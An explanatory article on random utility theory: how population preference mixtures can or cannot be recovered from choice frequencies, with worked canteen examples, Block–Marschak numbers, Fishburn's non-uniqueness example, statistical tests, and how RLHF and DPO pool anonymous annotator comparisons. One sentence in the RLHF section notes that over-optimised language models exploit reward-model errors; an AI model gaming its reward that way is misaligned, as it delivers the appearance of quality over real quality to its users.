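# Recovering a population's preferences from choice frequencies, and what pooled human feedback can teach an AI system

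## What choice frequencies show and what they hide

Random utility theory is a branch of economics and mathematical psychology that explains random-looking choices by variation in preferences. A menu is a set of options from which a person picks one. A choice frequency is the share of a population that picks a given option from a given menu. In the theory, each person has a ranking, a strict order of all the options from best to worst, and picks the option on the menu that ranks highest. The preference mixture is the share of the population that holds each ranking.

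Researchers can usually observe choice frequencies, but they usually also want to know the mixture of tastes behind them, including which tastes exist, how common each one is, and who would lose from a change. Quite different mixtures can produce the same frequencies. Companies that build AI systems face a version of this problem because they train language models on large records of which of two responses people preferred.

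### A three-option example

A survey asks each person one question, a choice between two of the three options a, b and c, and every pair comes out 50–50. A ranking lists the best option first, so abc means a over b over c. A population that is half abc and half cba would give these results, and so would one that is half bac and half cab. The table lists what a person with each ranking picks from each menu.

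| Menu | abc | cba | bac | cab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | b | a |
| a or c | a | c | a | c |
| b or c | b | c | b | c |
| a, b or c | a | c | b | c |

In a population split evenly between abc and cba people, the two groups cancel each other out on every pair. The same is true of an even split between bac and cab people, though the two populations have no ranking in common. Suppose a canteen has to drop one of three dishes. Dropping b would take away nobody's favourite in the abc–cba population, but it would take away the favourite of half the people in the bac–cab population, where a is nobody's favourite.

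Two mixtures are observationally equivalent when they yield the same frequencies for every kind of observation available. The identified set is the set of all mixtures that fit the data equally well. The term also refers to the set of values that a quantity takes across those mixtures. A mixture or a quantity is identified when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. In the example, solving the three equations (one per pair) shows that the identified set consists of every mixture in which each ranking is as common as its reverse, including an even spread over all six rankings. Across this set, the share of people whose favourite is b ranges from zero to one half. The share who prefer a to b is always one half, so that quantity is identified even though the mixture is not.

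The two populations differ in the last row of the table. Given all three options, the abc–cba population splits between a and c, and the bac–cab population splits between b and c. With three options, the choice frequencies from all the menus together always determine the whole mixture. For instance, the share of abc people is the share who pick b when only b and c are on offer, minus the share who pick b when a is also available. The people who stop picking b when a is added are exactly those who rank a first, b second and c last.

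### Why more answers do not help

A survey with 100 answers per pair will typically miss the true split by about five percentage points. With a million answers per pair, the typical error falls to a twentieth of a point. In the example, the extra answers make it nearly certain that the pairs split evenly, but the share of people whose favourite is b could still be anything from zero to one half. More answers of the same kind can't narrow that range, because the problem is a lack of identification rather than a lack of data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies comparisons with no record of who answered. It shows that when two models imply the same observations, any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, so no test has a better worst-case error rate than a coin toss.

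Whether this matters depends on the question. A shop forecasting how many customers will take a when only a and b are in stock needs only the frequency for that pair, and every mixture in the identified set gives the same forecast. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, warns about counterfactual and policy questions that rely on more than choice frequencies, because their answers can differ between mixtures that fit the data. The canteen's question about favourites is one of these if the canteen has only pairwise data.

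Around 1960, H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak set out the random utility model, the hypothesis that choice frequencies come from a fixed mixture of preferences, with each chooser taking the best option on the menu. They also showed that the mixture is unique when there are three options or fewer. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne worked out which sets of frequencies can come from such a mixture. Peter Fishburn's 1998 example with four options, in which two mixtures with no ranking in common produce the same choice frequencies on every menu, became the standard proof that uniqueness can fail even with complete data. Turansick explains that this happens because the frequencies give the probability that w beats x and the probability that y beats z, but need not give the probability that the same person holds both preferences.

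Much of the later work is about conditions that restore uniqueness. In the best-known case, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) showed that choice frequencies determine the mixture if everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility (the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances). Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, finds that uniqueness still holds under some relaxations of expected utility but fails under others that look just as mild.

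### People who differ, and one person who wavers

So far, randomness has meant differences between people. Lin calls this the population interpretation and contrasts it with an individual interpretation, in which one decision maker's preference varies with a state the observer cannot see, such as mood or attention. The shares in the mixture then describe occasions instead of people. A person who holds abc on half of all days and cba on the other half produces the same 50–50 splits as a population split evenly between two fixed camps.

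The same equations apply whether people disagree because each of them wavers or because they fall into stable camps, but it makes sense to respond differently. An analyst can average out individual wavering. Averaging across stable camps produces a compromise that may suit neither, and it might be better to serve them separately.

Saravanan and colleagues add that when a survey has two buttons and no way to decline, some respondents may have no preference between the options, or may refuse the comparison, and click something because they have to. In their model, an even split could come from a uniform population of waverers, two stable camps, a population giving only forced answers, or many blends of these. Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish waverers from stable camps. If there are two stable camps of equal size, two strangers disagree half the time, but nobody changes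 their own answer. If everyone wavers in the same way, a person's two answers differ as often as two strangers' answers do. This assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first once the person's type is given, where a type is a group of people who share the same preferences. Respondents who remember their first click and repeat it to be consistent will look more settled than they are. Dealing with forced answers requires a different change to the survey, a button that lets people abstain.

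There may also be fewer preferences to recover than either reading implies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places the judgements people make when comparing AI responses on a spectrum, from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context of the question, to answers with no preference behind them. It argues that researchers should find out where an answer falls on that spectrum before they ask how to combine different people's preferences. That order seems right, though the field has few tools for the first step.

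### Order and strength

A ranking shows the order in which a person prefers the options, but not how strongly. Suppose 60 people prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x. On a common scale, getting their preferred option rather than the other is worth one unit to each of the 60 and five units to each of the 40. Then x wins the vote by 60 to 40, but y has the greater total benefit, by 200 units to 60. The vote would be the same if the intensities were swapped.

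So even an analyst who knew the full mixture of rankings could not tell which option does more good on average. The analyst would also need utilities, which are numbers that measure the strength of preferences, and some reason to think that one person's unit is comparable with another's. If people make more mistakes when options are close in value, how often a person wavers is some evidence of how strong their preference is. But this evidence is lost when answers from different people are pooled. If 75% of answers favor x, everyone might lean moderately towards x and pick it three times in four, or three quarters of people might always pick x and the rest never do.

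Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose timing each decision, on the theory that a person with a strong preference decides faster. Their method recovers the average utility difference even when people are anonymous and each answers only once. It relies on a specific model of how people decide, in which everyone must accumulate the same amount of evidence before choosing.

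### What the records contain

How much an analyst can recover depends heavily on the form of the records, and counting equations against unknowns helps explain why. Three options allow six rankings, whose shares must add up to one, so there are five unknowns. Choices from pairs supply three independent frequencies, and choices from the three-option menu supply two more, which is just enough. Four options allow 24 rankings and so leave 23 unknowns, but the frequencies from all the menus supply only 17 independent numbers. With four or more options, then, the frequencies generally can't determine the shares, and the shortfall grows quickly as options are added. There are exceptions because shares cannot be negative. For example, if everybody always picks the same option from each menu, only one ranking fits.

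Asking each person to rank every option removes the problem, because the analyst can then count how many people gave each ranking. People can rank four desserts, but they would struggle to rank forty essays.

Linked choices lie in between. These are two or more choices recorded as coming from the same person, who can be identified only by an arbitrary number. In the three-option example, suppose everyone chooses between a and b and then between b and c. In the abc–cba population, each person picks b exactly once. In the bac–cab population, each person picks b either both times or never. Each question still splits 50–50 in both populations, so the results differ only in which answers come from the same person.

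Choices between two options with no such record are pooled comparisons. They are the least informative of these forms and the cheapest to collect.

### How developers train language models on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and many of them go on to use human comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

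To turn these marks into something a training procedure can use, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y) and makes the chance of choosing one response over another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

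In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this rule to train a reward model, which gives each AI response a score. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The language model that developers want to improve then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Optimising the score too hard produces responses that exploit the reward model's errors, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

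Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to a prompt, and p(y) the probability under the tuned model. The objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. The formula then gives the chance of each human choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can train the model directly to make the observed choices likely.

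Human comparisons are no longer the only signal of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which another AI model does the judging, and mathematics and coding systems in which software checks whether the answer is correct. They think human feedback is still necessary where quality is subjective or depends on context, and people are most likely to disagree in those cases.

### Why pooling matters here

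The score r(y) depends on the prompt and the response but not on the person who made the comparison, so standard RLHF and DPO treat all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. Researchers often can't check this assumption because, as Echenique and colleagues point out, large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons from each person to estimate that person's preferences. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that an influential dataset from the AI company Anthropic, built to train helpful and harmless assistants, draws on about 115 annotators and does not indicate which of them made which choice. PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, records information about each user, which makes it useful for studying how preferences differ.

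Without such links, the data contain at most one probability for each prompt and pair of responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this is too little to recover the population's preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each user makes only one two-way choice. Their proof is the three-option example in another form. They describe each user by a list of weights on features of a response, such as length or tone, and assume that users choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. If half the users have one list of weights and the other half have the same list with every sign reversed, their preferences cancel and the population splits 50–50 on every pair of responses.

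This holds whatever the weights are. Half the users might want long answers and half short ones, half might want a formal tone and half a chatty one, or nobody might care about either. In each case, a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly gives every response to a prompt the same score, so the penalty keeps the language model at its starting point. When the splits are uneven, the scores differ, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices still cannot reveal the average of the users' own scores.

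## Testing whether any mixture of rankings fits the data

Recovering a preference mixture assumes that one exists, but some choice frequencies rule that out. Suppose 40% of diners pick a when a canteen offers a, b and c, but only 35% pick a when it drops c. No mixture of rankings can produce this, because everyone who ranks a above both b and c also ranks a above b. Dropping c should therefore keep everyone who picked a and perhaps add some people who liked c best.

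Contradictions are harder to spot by eye when there are more options. An analyst who knows the choice frequencies from every menu can detect all of them using a set of numbers that Block and Marschak found.

### Block–Marschak numbers

Write P(x, B) for the share of people who pick x from menu B. The Block–Marschak number for option x in menu A is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^k P(x, B)

The sum runs over every menu B that contains all of A, and k is the number of extra options in B. So A itself counts with a plus sign, menus with one extra option with a minus sign, menus with two extra options with a plus sign again, and so on. With three options, for example:

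q(a, {a,b}) = P(a, {a,b}) − P(a, {a,b,c})

q(a, {a}) = 1 − P(a, {a,b}) − P(a, {a,c}) + P(a, {a,b,c})

If the frequencies come from a mixture of rankings, q(x, A) is the share of people who rank everything outside A above x, and x above the rest of A. To see why, we can take a person who picks x from A and let B be the menu made up of x and everything that person ranks below x. B contains all of A, and among the Block–Marschak numbers for x, the person counts only towards q(x, B). P(x, A) is therefore the sum of q(x, B) over all menus B that contain A. The alternating formula solves these equations for q by starting with everyone who picks x from A and subtracting, without double counting, those who would still pick x from a larger menu.

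A share of people cannot be negative, so a negative q rules out every mixture. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Block and Marschak proved this, and Falmagne proved the converse, that at least one mixture fits if no q is negative. Turansick notes that Falmagne's theorem also covers uniqueness. For each option x and menu A, every mixture that fits gives the same q(x, A), so these numbers are identified even when the mixture is not.

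In an example population, 40% of people hold the ranking abc, 35% hold bca and 25% hold cab. When the menu is a and b, the abc and cab groups choose a, so 65% of people choose a. The same calculation for the other menus gives the left half of this table, and the formula then gives the right half.

| Menu | Picks a | Picks b | Picks c | q for a | q for b | q for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
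| a, b | 0.65 | 0.35 | – | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| a, c | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 0 | – | 0.35 |
| b, c | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 | 0 |
| a | 1 | – | – | 0.35 | – | – |
| b | – | 1 | – | – | 0.25 | – |
| c | – | – | 1 | – | – | 0.40 |

An analyst who has only the left half can now recover the shares. The number q(b, {b,c}) is the share of people who rank a first, then b, then c, so abc has 0.40. In the same way, q(c, {a,c}) gives bca its 0.35 and q(a, {a,b}) gives cab its 0.25. The three zeros in the two-option rows mean that nobody holds cba, bac or acb.

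In this population, 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, so a cycle of majorities is not evidence against random utility.

The canteen's figures are such evidence. They give q(a, {a,b}) = 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, so the share of diners who rank c first, a second and b last would have to be −5%.

Checking that no option's share falls when the menu shrinks is a complete test with three options, but not with four. Suppose 30% of people pick a from all four options, 45% pick it when only c is removed, 45% when only d is removed, and 50% when both are removed. The share of a never falls as the menu shrinks. But the 15% who switch to a when c is removed rank only c above a, and the 15% who switch when d is removed rank only d above it. These are different people, so removing both options should raise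 a's share to at least 60%. The contradiction shows up in the formula as a negative value: 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.30 = −0.10.

### The flow diagram

Samuel Fiorini's *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (2004) uses a network to prove that non-negative numbers are enough to guarantee a mixture. Each menu is a node, from the full set of options down to the empty set. For each option x in menu A, an edge carrying the amount q(x, A) runs from A to the menu that remains after x is removed. Each ranking is a path from the full set to the empty set that removes the options in order from best to worst. For instance, the ranking abc runs from {a,b,c} to {b,c}, then to {c}, then to the empty set.

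At every node in between, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out. In the table, 0.40 flows into {b,c} along the edge that removes a, and 0.40 flows out along the edge that removes b. When a mixture exists, both amounts equal the share of people who rank everything outside the menu above everything in it. But the amounts balance even when no mixture exists, because the frequencies on each menu add up to one.

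If no edge carries a negative amount, the analyst can build a mixture by hand:

1. Start at the full set and follow edges with positive amounts down to the empty set. The balance guarantees that there is always a way on.
2. Find the smallest amount on that path and give the matching ranking that share.
3. Subtract the share from every edge on the path, and start again.

Each round empties at least one edge, so the procedure ends, and by then it has assigned the whole population. In the example, the abc path carries 0.40 on all three of its edges, and removing it leaves only the paths for bca and cab. With four or more options, paths can cross in the middle of the diagram, so the mixture may depend on the choice of paths.

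### When people choose only from pairs

Falmagne's theorem requires choice frequencies from every menu, and 25 options make more than 33 million menus. Many datasets, including most human comparisons of AI responses, contain only choices between pairs.

For three options, the pairs still carry one restriction. If 80% of people prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, at least 50% hold both preferences, and all of those must prefer a to c. In general,

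P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

and the same must hold for every ordering of the three options. This is the triangle condition. The population in the table sits exactly at the limit, since 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1. If the share that prefers a to b rose to 0.70 while the other two stayed put, no mixture would fit.

Choices from pairs alone give a weaker test. If the canteen's diners split 35–65 between a and b and evenly on the other two pairs, their choices satisfy the triangle condition comfortably, and the problem appears only when the test includes the three-option menu.

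With up to five options, pairwise data fit some mixture of rankings exactly when all frequencies lie between zero and one and every set of three options satisfies the triangle condition. With six options, these conditions are no longer sufficient. Suppose people compare six dishes, a, b, c, x, y and z. Everyone prefers x to b and c, y to a and c, and z to a and b. All other pairs split 50–50. Every set of three dishes satisfies the triangle condition. Half the population prefers a to x, half prefers b to y, and half prefers c to z, but nobody can be in two of these groups. For example, a person who preferred a to x and b to y would have to rank a above x, x above b, b above y, and y above a, which is impossible. Three groups that cannot overlap would each contain half the population, so no mixture of rankings fits these frequencies.

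Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a one-paragraph proof of Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter's Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference, a general rule that covers this case. A mixture of rankings fits the data exactly when, for every list of choices (repeats allowed), the frequencies of those choices add up to no more than the largest number of them that a single ranking could make. For the list "a over b, b over c, c over a", that number is two, which gives the triangle condition again. The rule works for any collection of menus, but it doesn't specify which lists to check.

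Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, report that a complete test of pairwise data needs 40 inequalities for five options, 910 for six and 87,472 for seven. For eight options, nobody had a full list when Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) surveyed the problem in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*. The known lower bound was 488,602,996 inequalities, although eight options have only 40,320 rankings. Researchers are unlikely to find a simple list that covers any number of options. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, prove that deciding whether any mixture fits is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the size of the data would prove that P equals NP.

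The flow diagram lets an analyst avoid the list of inequalities by treating the frequencies on the missing menus as unknowns and using a computer to search for values that leave no q negative. A mixture fits the pairs exactly when such values exist, and the computer can prove it when they don't. For eight options, this means checking 1,024 Block–Marschak numbers rather than hundreds of millions of inequalities, though that count still slightly more than doubles with each added option.

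### Testing with a finite sample

Real data give only estimates of the frequencies. In the worked example, three of the numbers in the two-option rows are exactly zero. If a survey drew a separate sample for each menu, the estimate of each of these three numbers would be negative about half the time, even though a mixture generated the data. A negative estimate is therefore not enough to reject random utility.

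*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016; final version 2018) developed the test that most later work uses. The test finds the mixture whose frequencies come closest to the observed ones and measures the remaining gap. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large if some mixture had generated the data. To do this, the analyst resamples the data many times, shifts the resampled frequencies so that they centre on frequencies a mixture can produce, and measures the gap again each time.

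That centre is hard to choose. Chance produces bigger gaps when many inequalities hold with equality in the true population, as they do in the table's population, but we can't tell from a sample whether an inequality holds with equality or by a tiny margin. Kitamura and Stoye therefore require every consistent pattern of choice to have at least a tiny share in the simulated population. This slightly shrinks the set of allowed frequencies, so inequalities that nearly hold with equality are treated as if they do. The minimum share falls toward zero as the sample grows.

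They applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999. Here the menu is a household's budget, meaning the bundles of goods it can afford at that year's prices. The survey covers different households each year, so it cannot show one household contradicting itself, but the shares can still conflict. A household would contradict itself if, in each of two years, it chose a bundle it could have bought in the other year with money left over. If a mixture of rankings fits the data, the shares of households making such a choice in the two years therefore cannot add up to more than one. In one comparison the estimated sum was 1.006. Small violations like this were common, but no test on an eight-year block with three groups of goods gave a statistically significant result. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large if a mixture were true, was never below 0.17.

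It is unclear how reassuring this result is. Kitamura and Stoye note that when two years' budgets are very similar, the true sum tends to lie just under one, and sampling error often pushes the estimate above one. That explains the small violations, but it also raises doubt about whether the test could have detected a real one. Their simulations suggest that the test has reasonable power, and other researchers have used it to reject a different model of household choice.

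Until recently, computing time limited the test. Kitamura and Stoye first listed every consistent pattern of choice, up to 336,467. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021), in a paper also titled *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, start with a few patterns, find the best mixture of those, and then search for another pattern that would improve the fit. They repeat this until no such pattern exists, at which point the mixture is the best possible. Fifteen-year blocks, with about seven billion patterns, typically took five minutes, and the full 25 years took 16 hours. The violations remained small and insignificant over the longer blocks they report.

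Chang and colleagues turn the search for the next ranking into a shortest-path problem on the flow diagram, which suits graphics processors. On a pilot dataset with 25 options, this cut the computing time from 57 hours to about 25 minutes, and the test did not reject random utility (p = 0.14). When they repeated the test on random subsets with about half the options, the typical p-value was around 0.42, which suggests that surveys with few options can miss violations that a longer list would make easier to detect.

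They also tested two AI models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, by asking each to choose from 8,807 menus made up from 18 Apple Watches. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the items in random order. Here a mixture would describe variation in one model's answers, not differences among people. No mixture fitted either model, and the p-values rounded to zero. GPT-6 Luna's answers were further from fitting a mixture than DeepSeek V4 Flash's. With this many answers, even modest departures can be detected, so the distance from a fit is more informative than the rejection.

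### What a rejection can mean

A rejection shows that at least one of the random utility model's assumptions is false, but not which one. People may lack strict rankings, they may not pick the best option on the whole menu, or the mixture may change from one menu to the next.

The canteen's figures could have several explanations. Perhaps c is a slightly worse version of a, and a looks better beside it. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and it means that people's preferences depend on what else is on offer. Or perhaps the canteen serves c only on Fridays, when a different crowd comes in. Every diner could then have a fixed ranking, and the analyst would be wrong to treat the two crowds as one population. Randomly assigning people to menus rules out this second explanation, but field data rarely come from random assignment. Kitamura and Stoye had to adjust for the possibility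 that a household's spending is correlated with its tastes, and they acknowledge that the British population changed slowly over the period.

People may also give up when a menu gets long and take a default or nothing, which is called choice overload. Rejecting random utility is not enough to establish overload, so the economist Mark Dean and colleagues, who collected the 25-option data, also test a model in which people can switch to the default as menus grow. They count the result as evidence of overload only if the data are consistent with that model but not with random utility. Comparing rival explanations this way seems the most useful step after a rejection.

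### When people overlook options

A person can also have a stable ranking but fail to notice the option they rank highest. If half of a population picks a over b, it may be that only half prefer a, or that everyone prefers a but half didn't notice it.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, designed an online experiment around this possibility. They collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people, covering every possible menu. People had to solve a small puzzle, set at one of three levels of difficulty, to learn what each option was worth. A default option, worse than all the others, was always available without effort.

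Taking all the difficulty levels together, they rejected random utility but could not reject a model in which people's rankings vary and each person considers only some of the options. In this model, called logit attention, each set of options has a fixed weight, and the chance that a person considers exactly that set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets the menu allows. The attraction effect appeared only at medium difficulty, and they found no statistical support for choice overload. They estimated, also assuming a particular form of risk preference, that 24% of people chose something worse than their best option at high difficulty and 4% at low difficulty.

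The experiment also shows that choices can pass the test even when the recovered mixture reflects more than people's preferences. Random utility described the choices well at high difficulty and at low difficulty, taken separately. But no single mixture of rankings could explain the choices at both levels, even though the same people were choosing from the same menus. An analyst with data from one level would have recovered a mixture that partly reflected the difficulty of the puzzles. With logit attention, a single mixture was compatible with all three levels.

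Limited attention need not make preferences harder to recover if the analyst knows what form it takes. Suppose people notice each option with probability 80%, independently of the others and of what they like, and take a bad default if they notice nothing. When only a is on offer, 20% take the default, so the analyst can infer that 80% notice a. When a and b are both on offer, 64% of people notice both, 16% notice only a, 16% only b, and 4% neither. If a then gets 64% of the choices, 16 points come from people who noticed only a, and the other 48 come from the 64% who noticed both. So 75% of people prefer a to b, a ratio of three to one, although the ratio in the raw choices is two to one.

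Aguiar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An analyst who has data from every menu, a default of this kind and a known rule for how attention works can recover how often people consider each set of options. If some people consider the whole menu, the analyst can also work out what everyone would have chosen with full attention and use that to compute the Block–Marschak numbers. The analyst can then recover preferences as fully as under random utility, with the same ambiguity for four or more options.

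Without a known rule, the data support much weaker conclusions. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, the one a person picks could be their first, second or third favourite, so the choices usually yield only a range of possible preferences. If people might consider just one, the choices provide no information about preferences. When they applied the method to car insurance, their model could explain the purchases only if more than three in four households chose from a limited set of deductibles. Low risk aversion was enough to account for the data, whereas some earlier studies of risky choice had reported implausibly high aversion.

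## Checking whether the mixture is the only one that fits

When no Block–Marschak number is negative, an analyst can build a mixture that fits the data by following paths through the flow diagram. Before describing the rankings in that mixture as the types of people in the population, the analyst needs to know whether a different mixture fits equally well. The analyst can find out by counting equations for some populations and by applying three theorems by Turansick for the rest.

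### Counting unknowns and equations

The counts for three and four options follow a general rule. With n options, n! − 1 shares are free to vary, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A menu with k options supplies k − 1 independent frequencies, so all menus together supply (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 1. Pairs alone supply n(n − 1)/2 of these.

| Options | Free shares | Independent frequencies, all menus | Independent frequencies, pairs only |
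|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 45 |

Doignon and Saito (2022) prove in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* that the all-menus column contains no redundant frequencies. Random utility imposes inequalities on the frequencies, but no equations except the requirement that each menu's frequencies add up to one.

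When there are more unknowns than equations, there is always a way to raise some shares and lower others without changing any frequency. If every ranking has a positive share, a small enough change of this kind keeps all the shares positive and produces a second mixture that fits. So if every possible ranking of four or more options has at least a few holders, the mixture is never unique. McClellon (2015) showed this in *Unique Random Utility Representations* and concluded that failures of uniqueness are widespread.

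If some rankings have no holders, the count isn't enough to tell whether the mixture is the only one that fits. The change might require lowering a share that is already zero, which is impossible. Whether it does depends on which rankings have holders.

### Fishburn's example

Suppose a canteen serves two hot dishes, a and b, and two salads, c and d. Everyone prefers either hot dish to either salad. In one population, half the diners rank the dishes abcd, from best to worst, and half rank them badc. In another, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd. These are the two mixtures in Fishburn's example, and the table lists what each kind of diner picks.

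| Menu | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a | b | a | b |
| a, b | a | b | a | b |
| a, c, d | a | a | a | a |
| b, c, d | b | b | b | b |
| c, d | c | d | d | c |

In every row, the first two columns contain the same picks as the last two, so the two populations produce the same frequencies. The same is true of the six other menus with more than one option. Each population splits evenly when both hot dishes are available and is unanimous when only one is.

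A diner's preference between the salads can be seen from only one menu, the one with no hot dishes, and choices from that menu give no information about a and b. The canteen therefore learns that half its diners prefer a to b and half prefer c to d, but not whether these are the same people.

The difference could matter to the canteen if it wants to sell two set meals, a with c and b with d. Everyone in the first population can have both of their favourites, but everyone in the second who picks the meal with their favourite hot dish gets the salad they like less.

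The flow diagram for the example shows where the ambiguity comes from. Each line carries a flow of 0.50, and the letter beside it marks the option removed at that step.

```
            {a,b,c,d}
         a /         \ b
     {b,c,d}         {a,c,d}
         b \         / a
              {c,d}
         c /         \ d
        {d}           {c}
         d \         / c
                ∅
```

Half the population reaches {c,d} on the left, having ranked a first, and the other half reaches it on the right, having ranked b first. Half the population then leaves on the left by removing c, and the other half leaves on the right by removing d. The amounts on the lines are the same whether everyone stays on the same side, which gives the rankings abcd and badc, or everyone crosses over, which gives abdc and bacd.

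This can't happen with three options. Two groups can arrive at a menu by different routes only if at least two options rank above those in it, and they can leave by different routes only if it contains at least two options, so there must be at least four options in total. With three, each two-option menu has only one way in, so the amount on each line out of it belongs to a single ranking. The mixture is therefore always unique when the analyst has data on every menu for three options.

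### A test on the flow diagram

Turansick shows that more than one mixture can fit only when the diagram contains a structure like the one in Fishburn's example. A path through the diagram is supported if every line on it carries a positive amount. A ranking has a positive share in at least one fitting mixture if and only if its path is supported, since the analyst can always start building a mixture with that path. Fishburn's example has four supported paths, although each of the two mixtures uses only two of them.

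Two paths are branching if they reach a common menu from different menus and then separate again, either immediately, as in the example, or after sharing more menus. With five options, the paths for abcde and baced meet at {c,d,e}, both remove c, and separate at {d,e}. Turansick's first theorem is that the mixture is unique exactly when the diagram has no pair of supported branching paths.

One half of the proof builds a second mixture. Suppose two supported paths branch. Exchanging their lower parts gives two new paths that use exactly the same lines. Let r be the smallest amount on any of these lines. At least one old path and one new path use the line that carries r. If the analyst first gives the old path a share of r, that line is then empty and the new path gets nothing. If the analyst starts with the new path instead, it gets r. In both cases the analyst can assign the rest of the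 population as before, and the two resulting mixtures are different.

The other half shows that without branching paths, only one mixture fits. Once another supported path has joined a given path, no supported path can leave it further down, because that would create a branching pair. All the departures therefore come before all the arrivals, and between the last departure and the first arrival the path has a line that no other supported path uses. Only people with this ranking contribute to that line, so its Block–Marschak number is the ranking's share. In the previous section's three-option table, q(b, {b,c}) gave the share of abc for this reason.

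Doignon and Saito show that the condition can also be stated geometrically. Each complete set of choice frequencies is a point in space, and the points that populations can produce form a many-sided solid. A population in which everyone holds the same ranking sits at a corner, and mixed populations fill the rest. The corners for Fishburn's four rankings form a parallelogram, with abcd opposite badc and abdc opposite bacd. Its diagonals cross at the set of frequencies that the two mixtures share. Doignon and Saito prove that a mixture is unique exactly when an edge of the solid joins the corners for every two rankings in its support. With three options, an edge joins every pair of corners.

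### A test on the rankings themselves

Researchers rarely compute Block–Marschak numbers in applied work, so Turansick regards the first theorem mainly as a tool for theorists. The second theorem is more practical because it applies to any mixture that fits the data, however the analyst found it. The mixture fails to be unique exactly when its support contains two rankings that meet both of these conditions:

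- For some k, they have the same k options on top, but in different orders.
- They also put the remaining options in different orders.

Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, call two such rankings a separable pair.

For example, suppose an analyst finds that a mixture of 40% abcd, 30% abdc and 30% bacd fits the canteen's data. All three rankings have a and b on top. The rankings abcd and abdc agree on the order of the hot dishes, and abcd and bacd agree on the order of the salads, so neither of these pairs is separable. But abdc and bacd disagree on both, and exchanging their lower halves turns them into abcd and badc. Doing this for everyone who holds either ranking gives a population of 70% abcd and 30% badc. In both populations, 70% prefer a to b and 70% prefer c to d. The choice frequencies therefore match on every menu, and two types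 of diner explain the data as well as three.

The test works on whichever mixture the analyst finds, even if the diagram contains a branching pair whose rankings are both missing from that mixture, as abdc and bacd are missing from the first mixture in Fishburn's example. Every line into and out of the pair's shared menu carries a positive amount, so the mixture must include people who use each of those lines. If no two of their rankings differed both in how they arrive at the menu and in how they leave it, they would all arrive by the same line or all leave by the same line, and some other line would be empty. The mixture must therefore contain a separable pair of its own. When paths run together before separating, Turansick applies a similar argument to the shortest stretch that any branching pair shares, because no other supported path can join or leave partway along it.

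The test depends only on which rankings are in the mixture, not on their shares. If 50% abcd and 50% bacd is the only mixture that fits its own data, then 90% abcd and 10% bacd is also the only mixture that fits its own data.

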